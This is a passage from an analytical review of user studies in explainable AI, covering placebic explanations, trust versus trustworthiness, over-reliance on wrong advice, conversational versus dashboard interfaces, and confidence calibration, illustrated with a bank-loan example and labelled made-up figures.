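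The evidence from this famous experiment is weak. The small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people each, so the jump from 60% to 93% means that 14 people agreed instead of nine. A post on a statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), combines small and large favours and finds that an empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the true effect could easily be zero. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication by Folkes, did not reproduce the original result. People were less willing to help someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than someone who said "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening. Ellen Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

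The large-favour column may be more relevant to XAI. Someone just refused a loan has a lot at stake and will probably read the reason closely. An online participant rating a fictional refusal has almost nothing at stake, so an experiment could find a placebo effect that real applicants wouldn't show.

### The first placebic explanations in XAI

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether empty explanations make people trust an intelligent system. They believed theirs was the first user study to do so. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten got no explanations, and ten got empty, or "placebic", ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read how the app supposedly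 used the details, such as to calculate calorie needs, and how certain its recommendations were.

On a five-point scale, median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 with no explanation, 4 with placebic (empty) explanations and 5 with real ones. Two of the ten participants without explanations said they felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six of those with real explanations and eight of those with placebic ones. The groups are too small to show that placebic explanations make people feel better informed than real ones do, but the eight people who felt they understood after placebic explanations had learned nothing about the processing.

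Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad that the app recommended for lunch, but four people in each of the other groups did. This looks like a placebo effect on behaviour. However, one of the placebic messages was not entirely empty, because it included a claim about the salad: "you will reach the best result with the recommendation". The four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

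Later studies did not consistently find a placebo effect. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert tested 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 on Wiski, a website that recommends maths exercises. The placebo group read that Wiski recommended an exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". Their ratings did not differ significantly from those of pupils who saw no explanation. Real explanations, which included a chart of how many attempts other pupils had needed, raised trust above the levels in both these groups, but only when the researchers averaged several ratings. Answers to a single question about trust in the recommendations did not differ significantly. The average included ratings of how transparent the site seemed, which an explanation should raise almost by definition, but ratings of the site's competence rose too.

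Some explanations even lower people's opinion of a system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions about which Eurovision songs would win. Fewer of them followed the AI than in the group that got no explanation. Both kinds of explanation had some content, so neither was placebic, but the results are evidence against the idea that any explanation will increase trust.

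### Chess lessons with empty explanations

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) set out to show that comparing an explanation only with no explanation is too easy a test. They expected almost any coherent explanation to make users more satisfied, whatever its quality.

The researchers taught online workers two chess tactics: the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and the pin, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Each worker attempted up to ten practice puzzles, each requiring two correct moves. When a worker made a mistake, an AI assistant recommended the right move. One group got only the recommendation. A second group also got a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they could already infer from the recommendation. The third group got the recommendation with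 what the paper calls an actionable explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers wrote both types of explanation themselves.

Everyone then attempted up to five test puzzles without help and rated nine statements from 1 to 7. The statements covered satisfaction with the practice, satisfaction with the assistant and the explanatory power of what it said. The score for each puzzle rewarded speed and accuracy:

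score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

A player who found the two correct moves in 30 seconds would get 1/√60, or 0.129.

| Group | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

These averages leave out attempts that people didn't finish, that took over five minutes or that contained more than ten mistakes. This removed 163 of the 371 test attempts and left 70 people. Each group lost about 44% of its attempts, so the exclusions probably didn't distort the comparison in any group's favour.

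In the test, the actionable group scored significantly higher than the placebic group (p = 0.02), but not significantly higher than the group without explanations. None of the three ratings differed significantly between groups (p = 0.50, 0.85 and 0.21). From the questionnaire alone, a researcher would have concluded that neither the type of explanation nor getting one at all made a difference.

Shymanski and colleagues suggest that empty explanations gave people confidence in the assistant and in themselves, which helped during practice but left them unprepared for the test. This fits the scores, but the researchers didn't measure confidence.

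Contrary to the researchers' main prediction about satisfaction, people given placebic explanations were no more satisfied than people given none, and the small differences favored having no explanation. The researchers suspect the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. They still recommend placebic explanations as a baseline, but their results don't support the original reason, that any explanation improves ratings compared with none. The results better support the conclusion that ratings can miss a difference in what people learn.

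They also treat the lack of a significant difference between placebic and actionable explanations as support for their prediction that the two would be equally satisfying. With 32 and 35 people answering the questionnaire in those groups, the study would usually have missed a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so one type could have been noticeably more satisfying than the other.

### A larger test with pension decisions

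The same team addressed this weakness in *Beyond Satisfaction*, with 189 participants in three equal groups. Participants chose when fictional people should start claiming a US Social Security pension, which pays more per month the later they claim, up to age 70. They saw each person's expected lifespan and benefit level, made a choice, and then saw the best age. A placebic explanation might be that filing at 70 produced the most benefits for this person. The actionable version was that the person had a long lifespan and should therefore wait for larger payments.

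In the test that followed, choices were off by an average of 2.52 years in the actionable group, 2.87 in the group without explanations and 3.05 in the placebic group. The actionable group again did significantly better than the placebic group. Its advantage over the group without explanations was not quite significant for error (p = 0.07) but was significant for the bonuses people earned, which depended on the same choices.

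This time the researchers tested for equivalence, meaning whether they could rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin, in this case half a point on the seven-point scale. Satisfaction ratings for the two assistants were equivalent by this test, but only just (p = 0.048), and two of the three statements behind those ratings were about enjoyment. Explanatory power is closer to informativeness, since its statements include whether the explanations "helped me understand the scenarios better". For that rating, the researchers could establish neither a difference nor equivalence. So people seem to have liked the two assistants about equally, but it is unclear whether they could tell which explanations helped them.

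People who did better in the test gave higher ratings for explanatory power (the correlation between error and rating was −0.32). They may have recognised a helpful explanation, but they filled in the questionnaire after seeing their test results, so those who had done well may instead have credited the explanations for their scores.

In both experiments, the placebic group did slightly worse on the test than the group without explanations. The differences were small and could be due to chance, but they suggest a risk in using a placebic baseline alone. If empty explanations distract or annoy people, a real explanation can beat them without being any better than no explanation. Researchers need both baselines, and Eiband and colleagues had proposed the placebic one as a possible addition.

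### Trusting a model without understanding it

Real explanations can also produce trust without much understanding. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and developed a method to generate counterfactual images for it. The method alters an X-ray, mostly by making the lungs cloudier or clearer, so that the classifier changes its diagnosis.

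They randomly assigned participants to counterfactual images, to LIME, which highlighted the five most important patches of each X-ray, or to LRP, which produced a heatmap of important pixels. The analysis covered 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each participant predicted the classifier's diagnosis for 12 X-rays and then described what they thought it based its predictions on. They also filled in Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale and rated two statements, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the AI system". The table shows how far the counterfactual group scored above the other groups, in standard deviations.

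| Measure | Lead over LIME | Lead over LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the diagnosis | 1.55 | 1.47 |
| Describing what the classifier looks for | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Trust | Not significant | 0.58 |

Mertes and colleagues conclude that the LIME group's trust in the system might not be justified, because this group trusted it about as much as the counterfactual group did but understood it much less. The evidence that trust was similar is uncertain, because the paper reports t = −0.29 and p = 0.07 for this comparison, which can't both be right. If the t value is correct, p should be about 0.77 and the two groups trusted the system almost equally. If the p-value is correct, the gap was about half a standard deviation, nearly as large as the gap between the counterfactual and LRP groups. The paper's overall test for trust is consistent with either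 value.

The difference in understanding is real but probably smaller than 1.55 standard deviations. Participants could see the explanation while they made their predictions, and a counterfactual image tends to reveal the answer, which LIME's patches don't. If the redrawn lungs look clearer, the classifier must have diagnosed pneumonia in the original. The written descriptions are better evidence because participants couldn't read them off an image, and on that measure the counterfactuals' lead over LIME was less than half as large.

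It is also doubtful whether the counterfactual group's trust was justified. The researchers chose six X-rays that the classifier got right and six that it got wrong. After each prediction, participants learned the classifier's diagnosis, but the paper doesn't mention telling them the correct one. Without it, they could not have known how often the classifier was right. Someone can know that the classifier bases its diagnoses on cloudiness in the lungs, and predict them perfectly, but not know whether to rely on them.

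### Using wrong advice to separate trust from trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, point out that trust also depends on factors such as the person's expertise and personality and how risky the situation seems. Ratings of trust therefore can't be used as a measure of trustworthiness.

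To separate the two, a researcher can include advice that is deliberately wrong and see whether an explanation helps people tell it from correct advice. Suppose loan officers follow the bank's model at these made-up rates:

| Explanation | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% |
| Placebic | 90% | 60% |
| Feature attribution | 85% | 30% |

The placebic explanation makes the officers follow advice more often, whether it is right or wrong, while the attribution makes them much better at rejecting wrong advice. If the researcher asked the officers only how much they trusted the model, the placebic explanation might well get the highest score.

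Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, ran an experiment of this type in which 218 people judged how suitable six applicants were for a job. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an AI system. Three scores were accurate, and the other three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw explanations. The researchers measured how competent people thought the system was, how much they trusted it, and how far their own judgments differed from its scores.

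All three measures responded to accuracy, so people's ratings partly depended on how well the system was doing. But explanations had a harmful effect on behaviour. They made little difference when the scores were accurate, but when the scores were wrong, people who saw explanations stayed closer to those scores. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a similar result from a study by Bansal and colleagues with over 1,500 participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including incorrect ones, although people and AI together still did better than the AI alone.

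Hunsicker and colleagues compared explanations only with no explanation, so their experiment can't show whether the content convinced people or just having an explanation reassured them. A group given placebic explanations would help to tell which. If that group also stuck to the wrong scores, changing what the explanations contained would probably not solve the problem.

A single trust rating also can't measure trust and distrust separately, and some psychologists think they are separate attitudes that a person can hold at once. A loan officer might rely on the model for most applications while watching for signs that it has misjudged one. Visser and colleagues argue that this vigilance prevents people from following wrong advice, whereas lower trust would just make them follow less of both good and bad advice.

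### Using a simulation task to separate feeling informed from being informed

People can feel informed without being informed, like the eight users of the nutrition app, or benefit from information without feeling more confident. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews a study in which doctors looked at X-rays with and without annotations. Doctors who weren't radiologists made more accurate diagnoses with the annotations, but their confidence in those diagnoses hardly changed, so a researcher who asked only how sure they felt would have missed the benefit.

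A simulation task separates the feeling from the fact, provided the researcher removes the explanations before asking people to predict the model's decisions on new applications. Suppose the results were as follows (the figures are again made up):

| Explanation | "I understand how the model decides" (1 to 7) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 62% |
| Placebic | 5.0 | 62% |
| Feature attribution | 5.1 | 74% |

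The placebic and attribution groups feel about equally well informed, but only the attribution group has learned anything from its explanations. The 62% reflects what people can work out from past applications and decisions.

A good result here doesn't fully establish informativeness, because the information also has to be relevant to the user's own decision. An applicant might correctly predict that the model will refuse them again and still not know whether to pay off debt or wait for the missed payments to drop off their record. To test whether explanations inform such decisions, researchers have to give participants a decision of their own to make, as the chess and pension experiments did.

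### Whether satisfaction matters in its own right

One could object that all this undervalues satisfaction. There is good evidence that people ignore explanations they dislike, and an explanation that nobody reads can't inform anyone. Rosenbacke and colleagues' review includes two studies by Naiseh and colleagues on how doctors and pharmacists use explanations when prescribing cancer drugs. Some skipped the explanations because they weren't interested, because reading delayed the decision, or because the text seemed redundant, too complex or irrelevant. Several said they would be reluctant to use the tool at all because some decisions took so much effort to understand. One of the pupils using Wiski also admitted to not really reading the explanation.

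Satisfaction is worth measuring, but a high score shows at most that people are willing to read an explanation. Placebic explanations score well on satisfaction because they are short and easy to read. If the bank chose its explanations by satisfaction alone, it could end up with the empty sentence about the model's assessment. Eiband and colleagues quote Weller's warning that companies might use empty explanations to "soothe users".

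Shymanski and colleagues see a use for placebic explanations when someone wants a quick sanity check without the technical details. This seems wrong, because a reader can't check anything with an empty explanation. The chess assistant's phrase "the most advantageous" could have accompanied a bad move just as easily as a good one. A brief real reason, such as "two missed payments last year", takes no longer to read, and a loan officer can compare it with the applicant's record.

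The bank could reasonably use satisfaction as a tiebreaker. It would first find out which explanations help loan officers reject wrong advice and help applicants choose a sensible next step. If two did equally well, it should use the one people prefer, since they are more likely to read it.

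## Testing interactivity by comparing dashboards with conversations

An interactive explanation lets people ask follow-up questions. For example, an applicant who reads that an income of £45,000 would have been enough could ask whether paying off the debt would have worked too. To test whether interactivity helps, researchers give several groups similar explanations and vary what each group can do with them. Recent experiments often compare a conversation with a written report or with a dashboard, a screen on which the user opens charts and figures.

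### Three types of interaction

Bertrand, Viard and colleagues (2023), in *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, reviewed 48 studies that tested interactive explanations on users. They classed the techniques as selective, mutable or dialogic, according to the part each plays in how a person works out an explanation.

A selective technique lets the user choose what to see. The applicant might open the details about missed payments and skip the rest. A mutable technique lets the user change something and get a new result, for example by entering a higher income or by asking the bank's system for a counterfactual that leaves income unchanged. In a dialogic technique, the user and the system take turns, so the applicant can ask why the debt counted against them and then ask a follow-up question about the answer.

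One interface can combine all three. When a user clicks on prepared questions in a chat window, they are mostly selecting from explanations that somebody else has already chosen, even though the window looks like a conversation.

### Five versions of a loan decision

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to judge whether the same ten loan applicants were creditworthy, based on 11 features including income, loan amount and credit history. Participants first decided alone, then saw a model's recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers chose the cases so the model was right about seven applicants and wrong about three. In a pilot, 20 people working without the model were right about 60% of the time, so participants could benefit from its advice.

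One group saw only the recommendations. The other four could also consult five kinds of explanation: a SHAP feature attribution, a counterfactual, a what-if tool for entering new values, a chart of how one feature affects the model's results in general, and the path through a decision tree that led to the recommendation. These four groups differed in how they accessed the explanations.

| Group | People | How they reached the explanations | Average time |
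|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 61 | No explanations | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 61 | Tabs, one for each kind | 34 min |
| Conversation | 62 | A chat window with prepared questions, buttons and menus | 52 min |
| Steered conversation | 61 | The same, with prompts to check the features they had relied on | 45 min |
| Language model | 61 | Any typed question, answered by GPT-4 using the five methods | 62 min |

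In the conversations, people had to view at least two kinds of explanation before moving on, which probably accounts for some of the extra time. He and colleagues recruited the language-model group later, as a follow-up that wasn't in their preregistered plan, so differences between that group and the others could partly reflect who signed up.

To measure understanding, the researchers asked people to rate statements such as "I can understand why the system provided specific explanations." They also wanted an objective measure. For each decision, participants named the three features that had influenced them most, and the researchers compared these with SHAP's ranking of the features for the model. The comparison used a score called nDCG, in which the top-ranked of the 11 features is worth 11 points, the next is worth 10, and so on down to 1. In the usual formula, the second and third choices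 count for less than the first:

score = (r₁ + r₂ / log₂3 + r₃ / 2) / 21.8

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the points for the three features in the order the person named them, and 21.8 is the highest possible sum. Naming the features that SHAP ranks first, fourth and second gives a score of 0.97. A person who misses the top four and names the fifth, sixth and seventh still scores 0.61, so someone can get a middling score while knowing little about which features matter most.

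A bigger problem is that participants named the features behind their own decisions. A loan officer who knew that the model relies mainly on income, but thought this a mistake and looked at credit history instead, would get a low score despite understanding the model. The measure seems to reflect agreement with the model's priorities at least as much as understanding of them. Consistent with this, participants who scored higher accepted the model's advice more often (correlation 0.47).

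The study measured trust with three scales from an existing questionnaire about automation. These covered how reliable and competent the system seemed, how understandable and predictable it seemed, and how much participants trusted it overall.

The tests by He and colleagues support much less than their abstract's claim that the conversation can produce better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. Ratings of understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two button-based conversations, and the researchers conclude that the results do not support their hypothesis about understanding. On the objective measure, only the language-model group stood out, doing significantly worse than the other three groups with explanations.

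On trust, people with the dashboard or a button-based conversation found the system more understandable and predictable than the control group did. The conversations scored slightly but not significantly higher than the dashboard, and the interface had no significant effect on the other two trust scales. A person's general inclination to trust machines mattered far more than the interface, correlating at 0.77 with overall trust in this system. A study that recruited trusting people could therefore report high trust for almost any interface.

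### How often people followed right and wrong advice

The experiment's clearest results concern reliance. He and colleagues used two measures, both limited to cases where the participant's first decision differed from the model's recommendation. Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the participant switched, out of those where the participant was wrong and the model was right. Relative positive self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the participant kept their answer, out of those where the participant was right and the model was wrong. If a loan officer is initially wrong on four applications that the model gets right, and switches on three, the officer's RAIR is 0.75. A participant who always ended up with the right answer in both kinds of case would score 1 on both measures.

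The table also shows how often people ended up agreeing with right and wrong advice. These percentages follow from the published accuracy and agreement rates, because every participant saw seven right recommendations and three wrong ones. Rounding could shift them by a percentage point or two.

| Group | Final decisions right | Agreed with right advice | Agreed with wrong advice | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
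| Control | 62% | 76% | 70% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Conversation | 67% | 90% | 87% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Steered conversation | 64% | 85% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Language model | 63% | 87% | 93% | 0.48 | 0.11 |

Explanations made people agree with the model more, whether it was right or wrong. The steered group accepted correct and wrong advice equally often, although He and colleagues had designed the steering to make people think more critically. The gains from following correct advice and the losses from following wrong advice roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

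Participants over-relied on the recommendations, accepting too many wrong ones, but they also rejected some right ones. As a result, every group scored below the 70% it would have reached by accepting all ten recommendations. Simply making people more suspicious would not have helped. They needed a way to tell which recommendations were wrong, and neither the dashboard nor the conversation provided one.

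Some participants agreed with wrong advice because they had already made the same mistake alone. RSR, which excludes those cases, was much lower in the groups with explanations than in the control group. Based on the published averages, the difference was about 0.6 standard deviations for the dashboard, 0.8 for the ordinary conversation and 1.2 for the language model. The language-model group also scored significantly lower than the dashboard group, by about half a standard deviation. The dashboard and ordinary conversation groups differed by only 0.14 standard deviations, which was not significant. On RAIR, only the ordinary conversation group scored significantly higher than the control group, by about 0.6 standard deviations.

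The exact sizes of these gaps are doubtful. A participant's RSR depends on three decisions at most, and someone who made the same three mistakes as the model has no RSR. The averages are also inconsistent. When people in the steered group first disagreed with the model, they ended up right 55% of the time. For any one person, that figure has to lie between their RSR and their RAIR, but the group's averages are 0.26 and 0.52, both below 55%. Counting missing values as zero would produce this kind of mismatch. The percentages for right and wrong advice don't have this problem, and the language model also ranks last on them.

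He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Their evidence is indirect. Participants who rated their understanding or the explanations higher tended to have a lower RSR, but the correlations were weak (between −0.14 and −0.30), and a trusting disposition could produce both the higher ratings and the lower RSR. Researchers could test for the illusion directly by asking people to rate their understanding, write down how the model works, and then rate their understanding again.

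The chat logs may also help explain the language-model group's results. The group's 61 members asked 1,946 questions, and some asked for the chatbot's opinion, such as whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. If the chatbot answered by repeating the model's recommendation in fluent prose, people may have taken that as a second opinion.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues, which also found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on the incorrect answers, presumably because they gave people something to check.

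### A dialogue against a written report

Studies of dialogue systems mostly collect users' opinions and seldom measure how well people understand the model. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that measured understanding, reported in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*. Their result was better for interactivity than the loan experiment's.

The participants learned about a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. First, they guessed the model's predictions for several people without help, which showed how well they could do by intuition alone. In the learning phase, they made a prediction for each new person, saw the model's prediction and explanations, and immediately tried again with a slightly altered version of that person. Finally, they predicted the model's output again for the people from the first phase, without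 explanations.

Half of the participants read a report that listed all the explanations at once. The other half saw a chat window where they could click on questions, such as which attributes mattered most or what would have to change to switch the prediction, but couldn't type their own. In Bertrand and colleagues' terms, the chat was mainly selective interaction presented as a dialogue.

The two groups had done about equally well on the first test, but the interactive group did significantly better on the last one (p = 0.004). The effect was moderate. A person picked at random from the interactive group would outscore one picked from the other group about 65% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the model or how confident they were in their final predictions, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the benefit.

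Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. They excluded people who rushed, failed attention checks or didn't finish. They also excluded anyone who justified a final prediction by citing "Work Life Balance", a random attribute the researchers had added and that the explanations always listed as least important. Someone who relied on it may have been careless, but may also have misunderstood the explanations, and understanding is what the experiment was supposed to measure. The remaining groups were almost the same size (54 and 53), which is reassuring, but the exclusions could still have removed different kinds of people from each.

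Interaction helped here but not in the loan experiment, plausibly because the baselines differed. People with the loan dashboard could already choose which explanation to open, so the conversation may have added little, whereas people with the written report had to deal with everything at once. The benefit may therefore come from choosing what to read, in which case a well-organised dashboard might have done as well as the chat window. The tasks also differed, since people in one experiment predicted what the model would do and people in the other judged when to overrule it.

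Mindlin and colleagues also looked at what people asked. They compared the 15 interactive participants who improved most with the 15 who improved least. The first set asked more often what would happen if a single attribute changed, typically after asking which attributes mattered most. Yet both sets rated the answers about single changes as the least useful kind. If the bank removed the explanations that applicants rated lowest, it might remove the ones that taught them most. (This is only a correlation, since people who learn quickly may also ask better questions.)

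### A model with mistakes for users to find

People who can predict a model's decisions don't necessarily notice which ones are bad. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether people could find and correct a model's systematic errors.

The task was to predict how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, from the weather, season, time of day and type of day. The researchers trained the model on too little data, which raised its average error from about 80 rentals to about 130 and produced some implausible patterns in its predictions, such as more rentals in high winds. All participants saw the same dashboard, with a chart of how each feature contributed to the prediction. One group could also chat with an assistant based on a language model, while the other could read a fixed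 set of questions and answers.

The 42 participants practised on 16 examples, half of which the model predicted badly. After each one, they learned how accurate the model's prediction and their own had been. They then made predictions for new examples, without feedback or assistance, and could earn a bonus of up to £8. Finally, they answered eight questions about how the model worked and eight about where it went wrong.

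| Measure | Chat | Fixed answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (rentals) | 101 | 98 | 121 for the model alone |
| Questions about how the model works | 50% right | 47% right | 20% by guessing |
| Questions about where it goes wrong | 34% right | 31% right | 17% by guessing |

Participants as a whole clearly beat the model, but none of the differences between the groups was significant, and all were below 0.2 standard deviations. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect even a much larger sample to change this much, but that is too confident. With about 21 people per group, the study would reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, and its results are compatible with a moderate advantage for either kind of help.

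The participants' success is also hard to attribute to the explanations. People know that few cyclists go out in a gale, so they could correct the model's predictions for windy hours without understanding the model. They identified only about a third of its weak spots, which suggests that they relied largely on common sense. The experiment did not include a group without assistance or a group without feedback, but the researchers plan to vary both in a full study.

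Still, unlike the loan participants, these participants did not follow the model when it was wrong. They knew from the start that it was imperfect and saw it fail repeatedly during practice. Seeing where a model fails may protect people from over-reliance better than any way of presenting explanations. If so, the bank should show new loan officers some past applications that its model got wrong before building them a chatbot.

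### Time, workload, usefulness and performance

Across 48 studies, Bertrand and colleagues found that interactive explanations took longer but improved perceived usefulness and the joint performance of people and AI. Results on mental workload and overconfidence conflicted. Newer experiments have found less favourable effects on performance and more complicated effects on time.

A conversation can save time if people know what to ask. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) had 134 industrial decision-makers use either a chatbot based on a language model or a dashboard for three tasks of increasing complexity. The chatbot lowered their mental workload overall and sped up the less demanding tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither interface was consistently more accurate. The tasks used factory data rather than explanations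 of a model, but a loan officer would probably notice something similar. Asking how many payments an applicant missed is quick, while comparing 12 applicants is easier with all of them on screen.

Perceived usefulness and performance don't always rise together. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, by Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, describes three earlier experiments that compared static and interactive explanations. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on student applications, people who could adjust features with sliders improved in both actual and self-reported understanding, but took longer. In Bove and colleagues' experiment on insurance, the interactive version increased satisfaction but not understanding. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people with interactive explanations found the AI's assistance more helpful for some models, but did no better than the AI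 working alone.

Many of these comparisons are biased towards interaction because the interactive version gives people more information. A person who tries ten different incomes sees ten of the model's estimates, while a person with a static explanation may see only one. If the first person understands the model better, the extra information could be the reason, and a longer static explanation might have had the same effect.

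Kölmel and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in an experiment with 64 non-experts. All participants saw counterfactuals for a model that sorted cases into two classes, and could generate new sets as often as they liked. The settings stayed fixed for one group, while the system varied them at random for another. The third group controlled the settings by giving some features more weight or ruling out changes to others. For example, a loan applicant with this control could rule out changes to their job and give more weight to their debts.

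Giving participants control changed how they explored, but it did not improve their understanding of the model or their satisfaction. Participants with fixed settings reported the best understanding, and those given control reported the most mental demand and frustration. With about 21 people per group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

The experiment also gave participants no decision to make, which leaves out the main reason an applicant would want control. Someone who can't change jobs gains a lot from ruling out suggestions to do so, even if they learn nothing more about how the model works. The experiment is evidence that control doesn't help people understand a model much, but it provides little evidence about whether control leads to better advice.

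### A quality of the explanation or a feature of the interface

Most of the eight attributes describe something people want from an explanation or a model. Interactivity could instead be a feature of the interface, like its layout, that is worth having only if it improves another attribute.

One can often change the interface without changing the explanation, which supports this reading. The −0.12 beside the applicant's income is the same number on paper, on a dashboard and in a chat. *SimXAI* (2026) took TalkToModel, an existing system that answers questions about a model, and replaced only the part that handles the conversation. Over 30 sessions, people got more answers right and needed fewer steps with the new version, and they preferred it.

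On this reading, a high score for interactivity is neither good nor bad in itself. In the language-model version of the loan experiment, people could ask whatever they liked, yet they accepted more wrong advice than users of any other version. An evaluator who scored that version higher for its interactivity would have rewarded a feature that may have led people to accept the wrong advice.

The opposing view is that an explanation is a process between two parties, and its content depends on what the recipient asks. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) cites Miller's argument that the explainer should use conversation to give the other person the information they need to understand the causes of an event. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, go further and treat the whole exchange as the explanation, including its timing, tone and repair of misunderstandings.

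Mathur and Desai imagine Margaret, a 72-year-old whose health app tells her to discuss something with her doctor. When she asks what the concern is, the app lists blood pressure averages and a score for how regularly she takes her medication. The answer is accurate but confuses her, and she never mentions it to the doctor. They blame the app for not responding to her as a conversational partner would. But the example is invented, and a single message in plain words might have worked just as well, in which case the problem would be accessibility rather than interactivity.

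A stronger argument is that some explanations can't exist without interaction. *ReasonX* (2026), a method for explaining models, lets users add and withdraw constraints and use part of one answer in their next question. An applicant could rule out a new job, see that the remaining option requires paying off £6,000 of debt, and then ask what would happen if they could pay off only £3,000. No written report could cover every such request, since even four inputs with ten possible values each would require listing 10,000 estimates.

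Both readings are right about different types of interaction. Selecting belongs to the interface, since the explanations exist whether or not anyone opens them. Changing an input belongs to the explanation, because the model has to calculate something new. A dialogue can be either. Clicking on a prepared question only retrieves an answer, while a language model that writes a new answer each time adds content, and some of it may be false. An evaluator then has to check the answers for faithfulness as well as the method behind them. (In explanatory debugging, the user's correction changes the model itself, so interactivity there goes beyond both the explanation and the interface.)

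Researchers could separate the two effects by pairing participants. One applicant in each pair asks the bank's system any questions they like, and the other reads the transcript but can't add questions. Both then predict the model's decisions on new applications and choose a next step for themselves. If the readers do as well as the people who asked, the benefit comes from the answers, and the bank could publish the most useful ones on a web page. If the people who asked do better, choosing the questions also helps, and a static page would lose that benefit.

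## Testing confidence and transferability against what users can do

A result about "confidence" can refer to any of three quantities. In the 2019 survey, the word means the model's stability. In many interfaces, it means a score shown beside the model's answer. In questionnaires, it usually means how certain the user feels.

Suppose the bank refuses two applicants whose estimates are both 0.42. The screen therefore shows a 58% chance that each would fail to repay. The bank then retrains its model 20 times, each time on a slightly different sample of past borrowers. (The figures are made up.)

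| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed chance of not repaying | 58% | 58% |
| Retrained models that also refuse | 11 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Loan officer's certainty that the refusal is right | 90% | 60% |

The displayed scores are identical, but the first refusal could almost as easily have been an approval, while the second is very stable. The officer is nevertheless surer of the first, perhaps because the first applicant's missed payments look like a convincing reason. A paper could therefore correctly report that confidence was equal for the two applicants if it defined confidence as the displayed score, higher for the first if it meant the officer's confidence, or higher for the second if it meant the stability of the decision.

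These figures don't show whether the refusals were right, since twenty models trained on records with the same gap can all make the same mistake.

### Calibration

Calibration is how well certainty matches accuracy. The displayed score is well calibrated if about 58 of every 100 applicants with a score of 58% would fail to repay. A loan officer is well calibrated if, when they feel 80% sure of a decision, they are right about 80% of the time.

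A user's confidence can be well calibrated without showing which judgments are more likely to be wrong. Suppose two officers each judge 100 applications and get 80 right. The first reports being 80% sure of every judgment. The second is 96% sure of 50 judgments, of which 48 are right, and 64% sure of the other 50, of which 32 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. If the bank can recheck only 50 of the second officer's judgments, it can choose the less certain ones and find 18 of the 20 mistakes. The first officer is equally sure of every judgment, so the bank would have to choose 50 at random and would find about ten.

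Displayed scores are often poorly calibrated because of how models produce them. An image classifier typically calculates a number for every possible answer, rescales the numbers to add up to 1, and gives the answer with the highest. The score shows how far ahead of the alternatives that answer came. Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024), in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warn that it is not strictly the probability that the answer is right. Checking whether a score of 0.9 means "right nine times in ten" requires comparing many scores with the correct answers.

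### Judging a classifier from its score

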